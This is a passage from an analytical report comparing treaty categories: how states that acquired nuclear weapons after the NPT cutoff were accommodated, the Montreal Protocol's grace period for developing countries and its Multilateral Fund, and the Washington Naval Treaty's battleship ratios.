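Pakistan's legal position is the same as India's. It is outside the NPT, it first tested after the cutoff, and the NSG's 1992 rule applies to it. In the Security Council debate of June 1998, its delegate said India had left it no choice but to test.

In November 2005 Pakistan asked the Bush administration to treat it the same as India, and to give a "cogent reason" if it refused, according to Dawn. It has repeated the request since. Bano, writing for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports that American officials called India's case unique. One difference was Pakistan's export record. In 2004 Pakistan confirmed that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading scientist in its nuclear programme, had shared enrichment technology with Iran, Libya and North Korea. The United States also had a stronger strategic reason to favour India, as a counterweight to China. It had largely ignored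 Pakistan's weapons programme in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

Pakistan instead obtained reactors from China through grandfathering. China contracted in 1990 and 2000 to build two reactors at Chashma, in Punjab, and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004. It later agreed to build two more and argued that the earlier arrangements covered them too, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) objected that China was privately relying on a contract from the 1980s, whereas the United States had at least asked the NSG for permission to trade with India. Hibbs reports that China still exports power plants to Pakistan and that it claims all the supply agreements date from before 1992.

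A grandfather clause limits trade only if others can check what existed on the cutoff date. If an old framework agreement covers any reactor the two governments later decide to build, the exception has no clear end. But other governments had a reason not to press China about its reactor sale to Pakistan. In 2010, diplomats in Delhi told the Business Standard that there would be "no parity between India and Pakistan", because China would not bring the sale to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and so Pakistan would get no formal exemption.

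Pakistan gets reactors and fuel, and in exchange allows the IAEA to inspect the imported plants. It has given up nothing in its weapons programme, but it depends on one supplier and has no formal exemption like India's.

### Israel

Israel secretly acquired the ability to build a nuclear device in about 1967, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. This was close to the cutoff, but Israel had not tested a device. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, which some analysts attribute to an Israeli nuclear test. If they are right, the test came more than twelve years too late to count under the treaty. Israel has never joined the NPT and neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

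Israel's arrangement with the United States dates from 26 September 1969, when President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir met alone at the White House. No written record of the conversation has come to light, so historians have pieced it together from declassified American memoranda and later accounts. In their reconstruction, Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor announce that it had one, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the NPT. American officials' visits to the Dimona reactor to check for weapons work ended soon afterward.

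Israel had long promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, had told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or advertised did not count as introduced. By that definition, Israel could have an arsenal and keep its promise. Israel's silence also suited the United States, which could keep urging other countries to join the NPT without openly approving an exception.

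At NPT conferences, other states have protested Israel's position outside the treaty. Arab governments wanted the 1995 resolution on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction because of it. The 2015 review conference failed after the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on the zone. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that at the 2026 meeting, Iran and others complained that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked inspected nuclear facilities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Israel has no exemption from the NSG's rule, so it remains shut out of most nuclear trade.

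### North Korea

North Korea is the only state that acquired nuclear weapons after the cutoff and had joined the NPT before building them. It joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1985. After the IAEA found gaps in the country's account of its plutonium and asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the three months' notice ran out. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, which were never finished.

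That agreement collapsed in 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

Whether the withdrawal took legal effect depends on what the suspension did. If it only paused the notice period, one more day was enough. If it cancelled the notice, North Korea had to give notice again and could not have left before April 2003. Some governments and lawyers also question whether the 2003 announcement met Article X's other conditions, which include notifying every party and explaining the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. If the announcement did not meet them, North Korea may still be a party. But the UN and the IAEA have repeatedly called on North Korea to return to the treaty, which the Arms Control Association takes as recognition that it is no longer a party.

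The parties have never settled whether North Korea still belongs to the treaty. After North Korea's withdrawal, the chairs of their meetings put its nameplate away rather than rule on its status. The Arms Control Association doesn't count North Korea as a party, but its list of states outside the treaty names only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) includes North Korea in its count of parties.

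If North Korea is still a party, its whole arsenal violates Article II. If it has left, it is free of the treaty's duties but still responsible for breaches it committed as a member. In either case, it cannot be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, because it first tested in October 2006, after the cutoff and about a year after promising to return to the treaty. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on it since that test. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has enough material for at least 90 warheads, including the 60 or so it has assembled. The draft outcome document of the 2026 conference at first mentioned North Korea, but the draft's final version did not. South Korea's delegate regretted that it could not convey "even a simple message" on the subject.

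### South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear devices, dismantled them in secret and joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. President F. W. de Klerk told the public about the devices in March 1993. No other country has made its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

Because South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty, it could join on the same terms as any other non-nuclear state. If it had joined with the bombs, the parties would have had to decide on a temporary arrangement for getting rid of them, which the treaty does not provide. But dismantling them in secret made verification harder. The IAEA had to work out from old production records whether all the enriched uranium was accounted for, and inspectors could openly examine the weapons programme itself only after de Klerk's speech. They found no sign that any part of it was continuing.

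De Klerk's government had several reasons to disarm. The military threat had shrunk because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. White minority rule was also nearing its end, so a different government would soon inherit any remaining weapons. South Africa received no payment for its bombs and gained mainly in diplomatic standing. At the 1995 conference, South Africa and Indonesia proposed tying the NPT's extension to the commitments on reviews and disarmament that became part of the final package. South Africa joined the NSG the same year.

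### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in three new states besides Russia. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. The three states also had many shorter-range weapons, which Russia removed within months. Moscow kept control of the launch codes.

The NPT did not specify which states would inherit the Soviet Union's status if it broke up. Kazakhstan could point out that the first Soviet test had taken place on its soil. The United States wanted only one nuclear successor, and in the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promised to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states.

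Belarus joined the NPT in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine took longer, and in July 1993 its parliament claimed ownership of the weapons on its territory. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power reactors. The United States also paid much of the cost of dismantling missiles and silos. Ukraine joined the NPT on 5 December 1994, and the last warheads left its territory in June 1996.

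On the day Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum with it in Budapest, and matching ones with Belarus and Kazakhstan. The three powers promised to respect each country's independence and existing borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because they did not want to promise military help. The commitment to seek Security Council action covered only aggression involving nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there.

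Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov argued in 2016 that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the 1994 Budapest Memorandum also covers borders and conventional force. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and that August Russia blocked the NPT review conference's final document because it referred to the occupation. The United States and Britain have sent Ukraine weapons and money, though the memorandum did not oblige them to.

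It is unclear whether Ukraine could have defended itself with the Soviet warheads. It did not control their launch, and it would have needed time and money to replace the codes and maintain the weapons, against the opposition of both Russia and the United States. But it had engineers who had designed Soviet missiles, so it might eventually have succeeded.

Belarus may have Russian nuclear weapons on its soil again. According to Kristensen and Korda, Russia has been building the infrastructure to deploy them there, and in December 2025 the Belarusian president said that the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, had arrived. Belarus remains a non-nuclear-weapon state as long as Russia keeps control of any warheads. Germany, which hosts American nuclear bombs, is a non-nuclear-weapon state on the same basis.

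### How the outcomes compare

| State | Position under the NPT | Arrangement | What it gave | What it got | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Outside | NSG exemption, 2008 | Inspection of selected civilian reactors; pledges on testing and exports | Nuclear trade | About 190 |
| Pakistan | Outside | Chinese sales under a claim of grandfathering | Inspection of imported reactors | Reactors and fuel, without an exemption | About 170 |
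| Israel | Outside | Understanding with the United States, 1969 | No declared weapons and no open test | An end to American pressure to join | About 90 |
| North Korea | Disputed since 2003 | Sanctions, with its membership left unsettled | A freeze on plutonium, 1994 to 2002 | Fuel oil during the freeze | About 60 |
| South Africa | Non-nuclear party, 1991 | Disarmament before joining | Six devices | Diplomatic standing | None |
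| Ukraine | Non-nuclear party, 1994 | Transfer of warheads to Russia | About 1,900 long-range warheads | Reactor fuel, aid, and assurances that Russia broke | None |
| Belarus and Kazakhstan | Non-nuclear parties, 1993 and 1994 | Transfer of warheads to Russia | About 80 and 1,400 long-range warheads | Aid and assurances | None of their own |

No state that acquired nuclear weapons after the cutoff has become a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments instead gave India an exemption, kept silent about Israel and dealt with four others through disarmament. Pakistan's reactors depend on an exception that China claims but the Nuclear Suppliers Group has never formally approved. North Korea has had no comparable accommodation since 2002.

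Support from a powerful country seems to help explain these differences. The United States accommodated India and Israel, and China accommodated Pakistan, but China voted for the first sanctions on North Korea in 2006. North Korea had also broken a treaty it had joined, whereas the other three had never signed it. The size of an arsenal does not explain the differences, since India has more than three times as many warheads as North Korea but can buy uranium while North Korea is under sanctions.

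Because the definition has stayed fixed, India, Pakistan and Israel remain outside the treaty and are not bound by Articles I and VI, on transfers and disarmament, even though they have about 450 warheads between them. When Khan sold enrichment technology abroad, Pakistan had no NPT obligation to stop him. India partly filled this gap in 2008 by pledging to withhold such technology from states that lack it, but Pakistan and Israel gave no similar pledge in exchange for their own arrangements.

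## The Montreal Protocol's grace period for developing countries

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, and its parties have since tightened it into a ban on making or consuming new CFCs, with a few exceptions. About three quarters of its 198 parties are developing countries entitled to a later timetable, known as Article 5 parties.

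### How Article 5 works

To qualify, a party must be a developing country that consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of Annex A substances per person per year. Annex A lists five CFCs and three halons (chemicals used mainly to fight fires). *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The calculation weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, so a tonne of the most damaging halon counts as ten tonnes.

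A developing country qualifies for the grace period if its annual consumption is under 0.3 kilograms per person when the Protocol takes effect for it, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. The 1987 text, as UNEP reproduces it, set the closing date at ten years after the Protocol's entry into force, which is the same day. A developing country that was over the limit in 1990 therefore had almost nine years to get under it. Unlike the NPT's cutoff, this date was well in the future when the negotiators chose it, and a country qualified by consuming little.

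A qualifying party may delay its cuts by ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs". It calculates the cuts from its average consumption from 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever is lower. Because the treaty was written before those years, a country could raise its baseline by consuming more. During the delay, the party's consumption may not exceed 0.3 kilograms per head. In 1997 the parties added a separate baseline for production, calculated in the same way, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also reproduces later changes.

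UNEP's *Annex A* sets out the two timetables for CFCs:

| | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995 to 1997 |
| Freeze at the baseline | 1 July 1989 | 1 July 1999 |
| 50 per cent cut | No separate step | 1 January 2005 |
| 75 per cent cut | 1 January 1994 | No separate step |
| 85 per cent cut | No separate step | 1 January 2007 |
| Complete phase-out | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 2010 |

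The final deadline for phasing out CFCs was fourteen years later for developing countries than for developed ones, although Article 5 provides for a ten-year delay. In June 1990 the parties agreed in London that developed countries would cut CFCs by half in 1995, by 85 per cent in 1997 and completely in 2000. Each deadline for the developing countries covered by Article 5 was ten years later, so their final date was 2010. In 1992, at a meeting in Copenhagen, the parties moved the developed countries' final date from 2000 to 1996, according to NOAA, the US government's atmospheric research agency. They left the developing countries' dates unchanged.

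Suppose a developing country has 50 million people. Each year from 1995 to 1997 it makes 6,000 tonnes of CFCs, imports 5,000 and exports 1,000, so its consumption is 10,000 tonnes, or 0.2 kilograms per head. The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per head would be 15,000 tonnes. The baseline is the lower figure, 10,000 tonnes, and from July 1999 the country may consume no more than that each year. Its limit falls to 5,000 tonnes in 2005, 1,500 in 2007 and zero in 2010. If it had consumed 20,000 tonnes a year instead, its baseline would have been 15,000 tonnes, and it would already have exceeded the ceiling.

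A country with no CFC factory would have gained little from the grace period if every foreign supplier had closed in 1996. The Protocol therefore let producers in developed countries keep making CFCs for Article 5 parties' basic needs. From 1996, each producer could make as much for this purpose as it had on average from 1995 to 1997. The parties cut that allowance to 80 per cent in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010.

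### How the clause changed between 1987 and 1990

Two months before the Montreal conference, the clause was still unfinished. In UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987), it is titled "Low consuming countries" and would have covered any party, rich or poor, that consumed little in 1986. The draft left open whether the threshold would be 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms per head and whether the delay would be five or ten years, and it left the later base year blank. The final text restricted the clause to developing countries, but it set the ten-year delay and a higher threshold than either option in the draft. It also let countries qualify after 1986.

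The negotiators also gave developed countries an exception, and this one did use a past cutoff date. A developed country could add the output of unfinished CFC factories to its 1986 baseline if it had begun or contracted for them before 16 September 1987, the day governments adopted the Protocol, and had provided for them in national legislation before 1 January 1987. The exception suited the Soviet Union, which had planned new factories.

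Article 5 did not persuade China or India to join. The 1987 text promised to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes, but it created no fund and required nobody to pay. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only big CFC users among developing countries to have joined by the time of the London negotiations.

Their absence mattered because of how much they might consume later. Under the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, China, with 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 tonnes a year. India could have used about 250,000, roughly 25 times what it produced in 1990. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* reports an estimate that annual CFC production would more than double if China, India, Brazil and Indonesia joined and used the exemption in full. The ceiling was generous enough to alarm other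 countries, but it still caused resentment among those it applied to. At the London meeting, one developing country's delegate complained that the rules held such countries 70 per cent below the level of developed ones, and that CFC quotas were turning investors away.

At a conference in London in March 1989, the Chinese delegate Liu Ming-pu asked for a "more equitable formula" for the third world's allowed consumption, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs* (1989). He also proposed an international fund, paid for by the developed countries that produced most CFCs, to support research and provide substitutes free of charge. Britain and the United States rejected a new fund that May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *International Climate Fund to Save Ozone Gets Lukewarm Reception*, and the parties set up a working group instead.

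India cared at least as much about technology. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that two thirds of India's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find, let alone convert. Indian officials also feared having to buy patented substitutes from the companies that had sold the world CFCs. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 per cent of CFCs, and India argued that they should solve the problem they had caused.

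The United States dropped its opposition to the fund on 15 June 1990, less than two weeks before the decisive meeting. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, who had led that opposition, announced the change. The United States insisted on a clause stating that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems. Neither it nor the other industrial countries would waive patents, so the argument over technology continued almost to the end of the negotiations.

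India and China obtained a link between aid and developing countries' obligations. Article 5 now states that these countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" effective financial help and technology transfer. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because that help fell short may notify the other parties, who must consider the case at their next meeting. Until then, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it. The clause leaves every party's duties in place, but it gives developing countries a formal way to complain if donors fail to pay.

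London also changed who controls the timetable. The parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on chemicals the Protocol already covers. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. DeSombre notes that the 1987 rule required a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption, which favoured the big consumers. Since London, the two-thirds majority has had to include majorities of both developing and developed countries. Either group can therefore block a change, but no single state can, unlike under the NPT's amendment rule.

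The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) quotes Maneka Gandhi, India's environment minister, as saying on the last day that "many of our concerns have now been met". UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records India's delegate calling the original text discriminatory and promising to recommend the new one. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

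Developing countries took on a much heavier final duty when they accepted the London terms, which required them to stop using CFCs. The 1987 Protocol would have required them only to halve their use, after a ten-year delay.

### The Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund, agreed in London, began work on 1 January 1991. Developed countries pay into it according to the scale the UN uses for its own dues. Some delegations had wanted contributions to depend on 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, which would have charged the heaviest polluters more. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Gandhi had objected that India's likely share, about $40 million, was far below the $600 million its conversion might cost.

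The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of avoiding the banned chemical. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs a new production line, which would cost $2 million using CFCs or $2.6 million using a substitute. The Fund pays the $600,000 difference, and the factory pays the $2 million it would have spent anyway. The Fund's staff and its executive committee decide which costs count as "agreed."

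Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on that committee. They try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. The committee has been willing to deny funding. At its third meeting it rejected every work programme submitted by the agencies that carry out its projects, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. It later decided that the Fund would not pay to convert or close plants built after August 1995.

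DeSombre credits the Fund, more than the ten-year delay or the trade rules, with getting the large developing countries to join. The timing supports that view, since China and India stayed out when the treaty had only the delay and the trade rules. By early 1999, donors had contributed more than $847 million and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects.

Donors have paid in roughly $5 billion since 1991. The parties agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. For 2027 to 2029, the Protocol's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That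 is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need. Because Article 5 ties compliance to funding, this shortfall could give developing countries grounds to ask for more time.

### Limits on trade with non-parties

Article 4 gave countries a reason to join the Protocol by restricting trade with those that did not. Parties had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the Protocol's entry into force, and later had to stop exporting to them too. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Under a further provision, they were to consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped that idea in 1993 because customs officers could not have distinguished such goods from those made without CFCs.

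The parties could exempt a non-party from the restrictions if they found that it was complying with the Protocol's limits and had reported data to prove it. Under the July 1987 draft, this exemption would have needed renewal after two or three years.

A country that bought all its CFCs abroad had a strong reason to join, because Article 4 would otherwise cut it off from its suppliers. Article 4 put less pressure on China, which had twelve CFC factories in 1989, and India, which had four. DeSombre points out that such producers could have supplied other non-parties and formed a rival trading bloc. But both countries hoped to export manufactured goods, and Pfluger counts the threat to that trade among India's reasons for ratifying. As more countries joined, fewer were left to form a rival bloc. Every country is now a party to the original Protocol, so Article 4 matters only for states that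 have not ratified later amendments.

### Changing tiers

Article 5 has no rule for ending a country's developing status, so a country keeps that status even if its income rises. The parties keep a list of the countries that count as developing, and countries have moved both on and off it.

The countries that gave up Article 5 status asked to do so. Slovenia left the list in 2000, Cyprus and Malta in 2004, Romania in 2007 and Croatia in 2013. All five were joining the European Union or had just joined it, and EU members follow the developed countries' timetable. They left because of their commitment to the EU rather than any test in the Protocol.

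More countries moved the other way, into Article 5 status. At the London meeting, one delegate complained that his country fell "awkwardly" between the tiers because it was developing but consumed too much per head. South Korea was in that position and qualified for Article 5 in the mid-1990s, after its consumption dropped below the threshold. South Africa moved from the developed to the developing list in 1997, on the understanding that the Fund would not pay for commitments it had already made as a developed country. Several former Soviet republics, including Georgia, Moldova and Armenia, also gained Article 5 status as their economies collapsed. Russia did not, although it too needed extra time to phase out CFCs.

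A developing country can also lose Article 5 treatment by failing to report. In 1994 the parties decided that a country would forfeit it if it had not supplied its baseline data within a year of the Fund approving its national plan, which gave governments a direct reason to collect the data.

Article 5 status has no income test, so Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates still hold it although they are richer than most developed parties. Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates do not draw on the Fund, which removes part of the anomaly. A country's status stopped mattering for CFCs in 2010, when both groups of countries reached zero, but it mattered again with each new chemical because the parties applied the new delays to the old list of Article 5 countries.

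The parties shortened the grace period for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. In 1995 they gave developing countries until 2016 to freeze consumption and until 2040 to end it. In 2007 they moved the freeze to 2013 and added cuts of 10 per cent in 2015, 35 per cent in 2020 and 67.5 per cent in 2025. The limit is zero from 2030, apart from a small allowance until 2040, mostly for servicing old equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Montreal Adjustment* estimates that the new timetable cuts developing countries' HCFC emissions by 58 per cent compared with the first. Parties can therefore shorten a long grace period once substitutes improve, provided that most of the countries using it agree.

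### The Kigali Amendment's two groups

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced both CFCs and HCFCs in much cooling equipment. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in October 2016, the parties agreed to reduce them, and this time they divided the developing countries into two groups.

The second group has ten members: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The first contains all other Article 5 parties, including China. Article 5 itself provides only that the parties "may decide" to give a country the later dates, and a separate decision names the ten. Most have very hot summers and a fast-growing need for cooling, but the parties set no temperature or income threshold that would explain the list.

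| | Most developed countries | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC baseline years | 2011 to 2013 | 2020 to 2022 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15 per cent | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10 per cent in 2019 | 10 per cent in 2029 | 10 per cent in 2032 |
| Later cuts | 40 per cent in 2024, 70 in 2029, 80 in 2034 | 30 per cent in 2035, 50 in 2040 | 20 per cent in 2037, 30 in 2042 |
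| Final cut | 85 per cent in 2036 | 80 per cent in 2045 | 85 per cent in 2047 |

Countries count HFCs by their warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The baseline includes the HCFC share because a country still phasing out HCFCs will need some HFCs to replace them. If a country in the first group averaged 20 million tonnes of HFCs from 2020 to 2022 and had an HCFC baseline of 10 million, its HFC baseline is 26.5 million. The 2024 freeze would let it consume almost a third more than its 2020 to 2022 average. For the second group, the baseline years end in December 2026, and consumption has no limit until 2028. Very hot countries can also ask for an exemption for certain air-conditioning equipment.

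The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the tenth anniversary, reports that almost all parties have met their initial targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In Article 5 parties they started falling in 2023, the year after the first group's baseline period ended. The Fund has approved first-stage plans in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million. But the first group won't face a required cut until 2029, and the second group's freeze is more than a year away.

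### What the Protocol achieved

Developed countries moved first and quickly. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* reports that consumption of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each chemical does, fell by about 75 per cent between 1986 and 1995, from 1,159,070 to 282,090 tonnes. Until July 1999, the only CFC limit on developing countries was the per-head ceiling, and some used the time to expand. By the late 1990s, China was making 90 per cent of the world's halons.

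DeSombre wrote in 2000 that it was unclear whether the big producers would stop making ozone-depleting substances. Their growing output gave them more bargaining power, and Malaysia had already warned that its phase-out would be delayed without more money. About a third of the reductions expected from the Multilateral Fund's projects had happened.

China stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses in July 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline. After that deadline, Article 5 parties reported close to zero CFC consumption, apart from small amounts that the parties allowed for asthma inhalers. Some countries missed earlier steps, and the parties usually responded by agreeing a plan to return them to the limits. Worldwide, countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Protocol controls. In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World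 Meteorological Organization and UNEP expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

The gap between the timetables encouraged smuggling. Factories in developing countries could still legally make CFCs, which smugglers could sell in rich countries, where new ones were banned or heavily taxed. In some American ports in the 1990s, CFCs were second only to narcotics by value among smuggled goods. Industry estimates suggested that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs then in use came from the black market. The parties responded in 1997 with a system of import and export licences. DeSombre judged the smuggling tolerable because most of the demand came from car air conditioners and old cars wear out, which implies that the smuggling would end with the grace period.

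A more serious breach came after the grace period ended. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Old refrigerators and foam leak CFC-11 for decades, but emissions from leaks alone would have slowly declined, so somebody was probably making more. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese companies that admitted using it to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

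In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol traced much of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of how winds had carried the gas there. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some producers, but it disputed that the cases it had found could explain so much gas.

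Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and those from eastern China returned to their level before the rise, according to two papers in *Nature* in 2021. The illegal production had not appeared in national reports because the firms had hidden it from their own government. Scientists detected it because CFC-11 mixes throughout the atmosphere and has no natural source. They could not determine where the rest of the increase came from because too few monitoring stations were downwind of the other possible locations.

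## Lists, ratios and transition periods in other treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses a cutoff date, and the Montreal Protocol uses a grace period. Other treaties have fixed a ratio between navies, named countries in an annex, set a test that newcomers can pass, or let states choose their own category.

### A ratio of battleships

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept up their wartime shipbuilding programmes, and Britain had to try to match them. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the three navies abandon the battleships they were building and start no more for ten years. He proposed basing each navy's share on "existing naval strength", including work already done on unfinished ships (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). He argued that any other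 basis would keep the race going, because one nation was as free to compete as another.

Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships, defined as warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. The figures below come from *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924). In the first row, the figures for France and Italy are in metric tons.

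| Tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept at first | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 221,170 | 182,800 |
| Eventual limit | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Limit for aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set a replacement schedule that would bring the three largest navies to a 5:5:3 ratio in capital ships by 1942, with fifteen each for the United States and Britain and nine for Japan. France and Italy were each allowed a third of the American tonnage in capital ships but 44 per cent in aircraft carriers, a new type of ship that few navies had yet built.

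"Existing strength" depended on how ships were counted. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Japanese delegation put the British, American and Japanese navies at 147 to 100 to 70.5. A press cable of November 1921, held by the National Library of New Zealand, described the other method, which counted a half-finished ship as half a ship. On that count Japan's fleet was nearer 50 than 60 per cent of the American one. The method favoured the United States, which had thirteen unfinished ships on the treaty's scrapping list to Japan's six. The two sides also disagreed over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes wanted scrapped and which Japanese newspapers said was already in service. Japan kept it, and in return the United States could finish two more ships and Britain could build two.

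The gap between 60 and 70 per cent mattered because the two navies expected to fight each other. Japanese planners calculated that they needed 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners broadly agreed, so they insisted on 60. Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, overrode his own officers' protests and accepted the lower figure to protect the budget and relations with Washington. In return he obtained Article XIX, which barred the three powers from building new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, though not on Hawaii. This restriction made it harder for an American fleet to operate near Japan.

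The treaty gave states no way to earn a larger share. A party that thought its security had changed could call a conference, but any amendment needed every party's agreement. France declared on ratifying that the ratios did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship. Japan improved its position in the London treaty of 1930, which covered smaller warships. It was allowed tonnage equal to about 70 per cent of America's in those classes taken together, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. The chief of the naval staff tried to get the emperor to block the treaty, and opponents accused the cabinet of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces, but the cabinet secured ratification. The powers also extended the halt on new capital ships to the end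 of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

The Washington treaty was due to run until 31 December 1936, and to continue after that unless one of its five parties gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explains that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they all refused.

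Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy. American officials, in a document reproduced by ibiblio, described this as changing the 5-5-3 ratio to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. Cordell Hull, by then Secretary of State, had already accepted in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) that every nation should have equal security, but denied that this required equal armaments. At the next London conference, Davis explained in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State* that a country with a compact, easily defended position would gain a marked superiority from a navy as large as those of countries with long coasts and distant possessions. He also pointed out that parity is itself a ratio. The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

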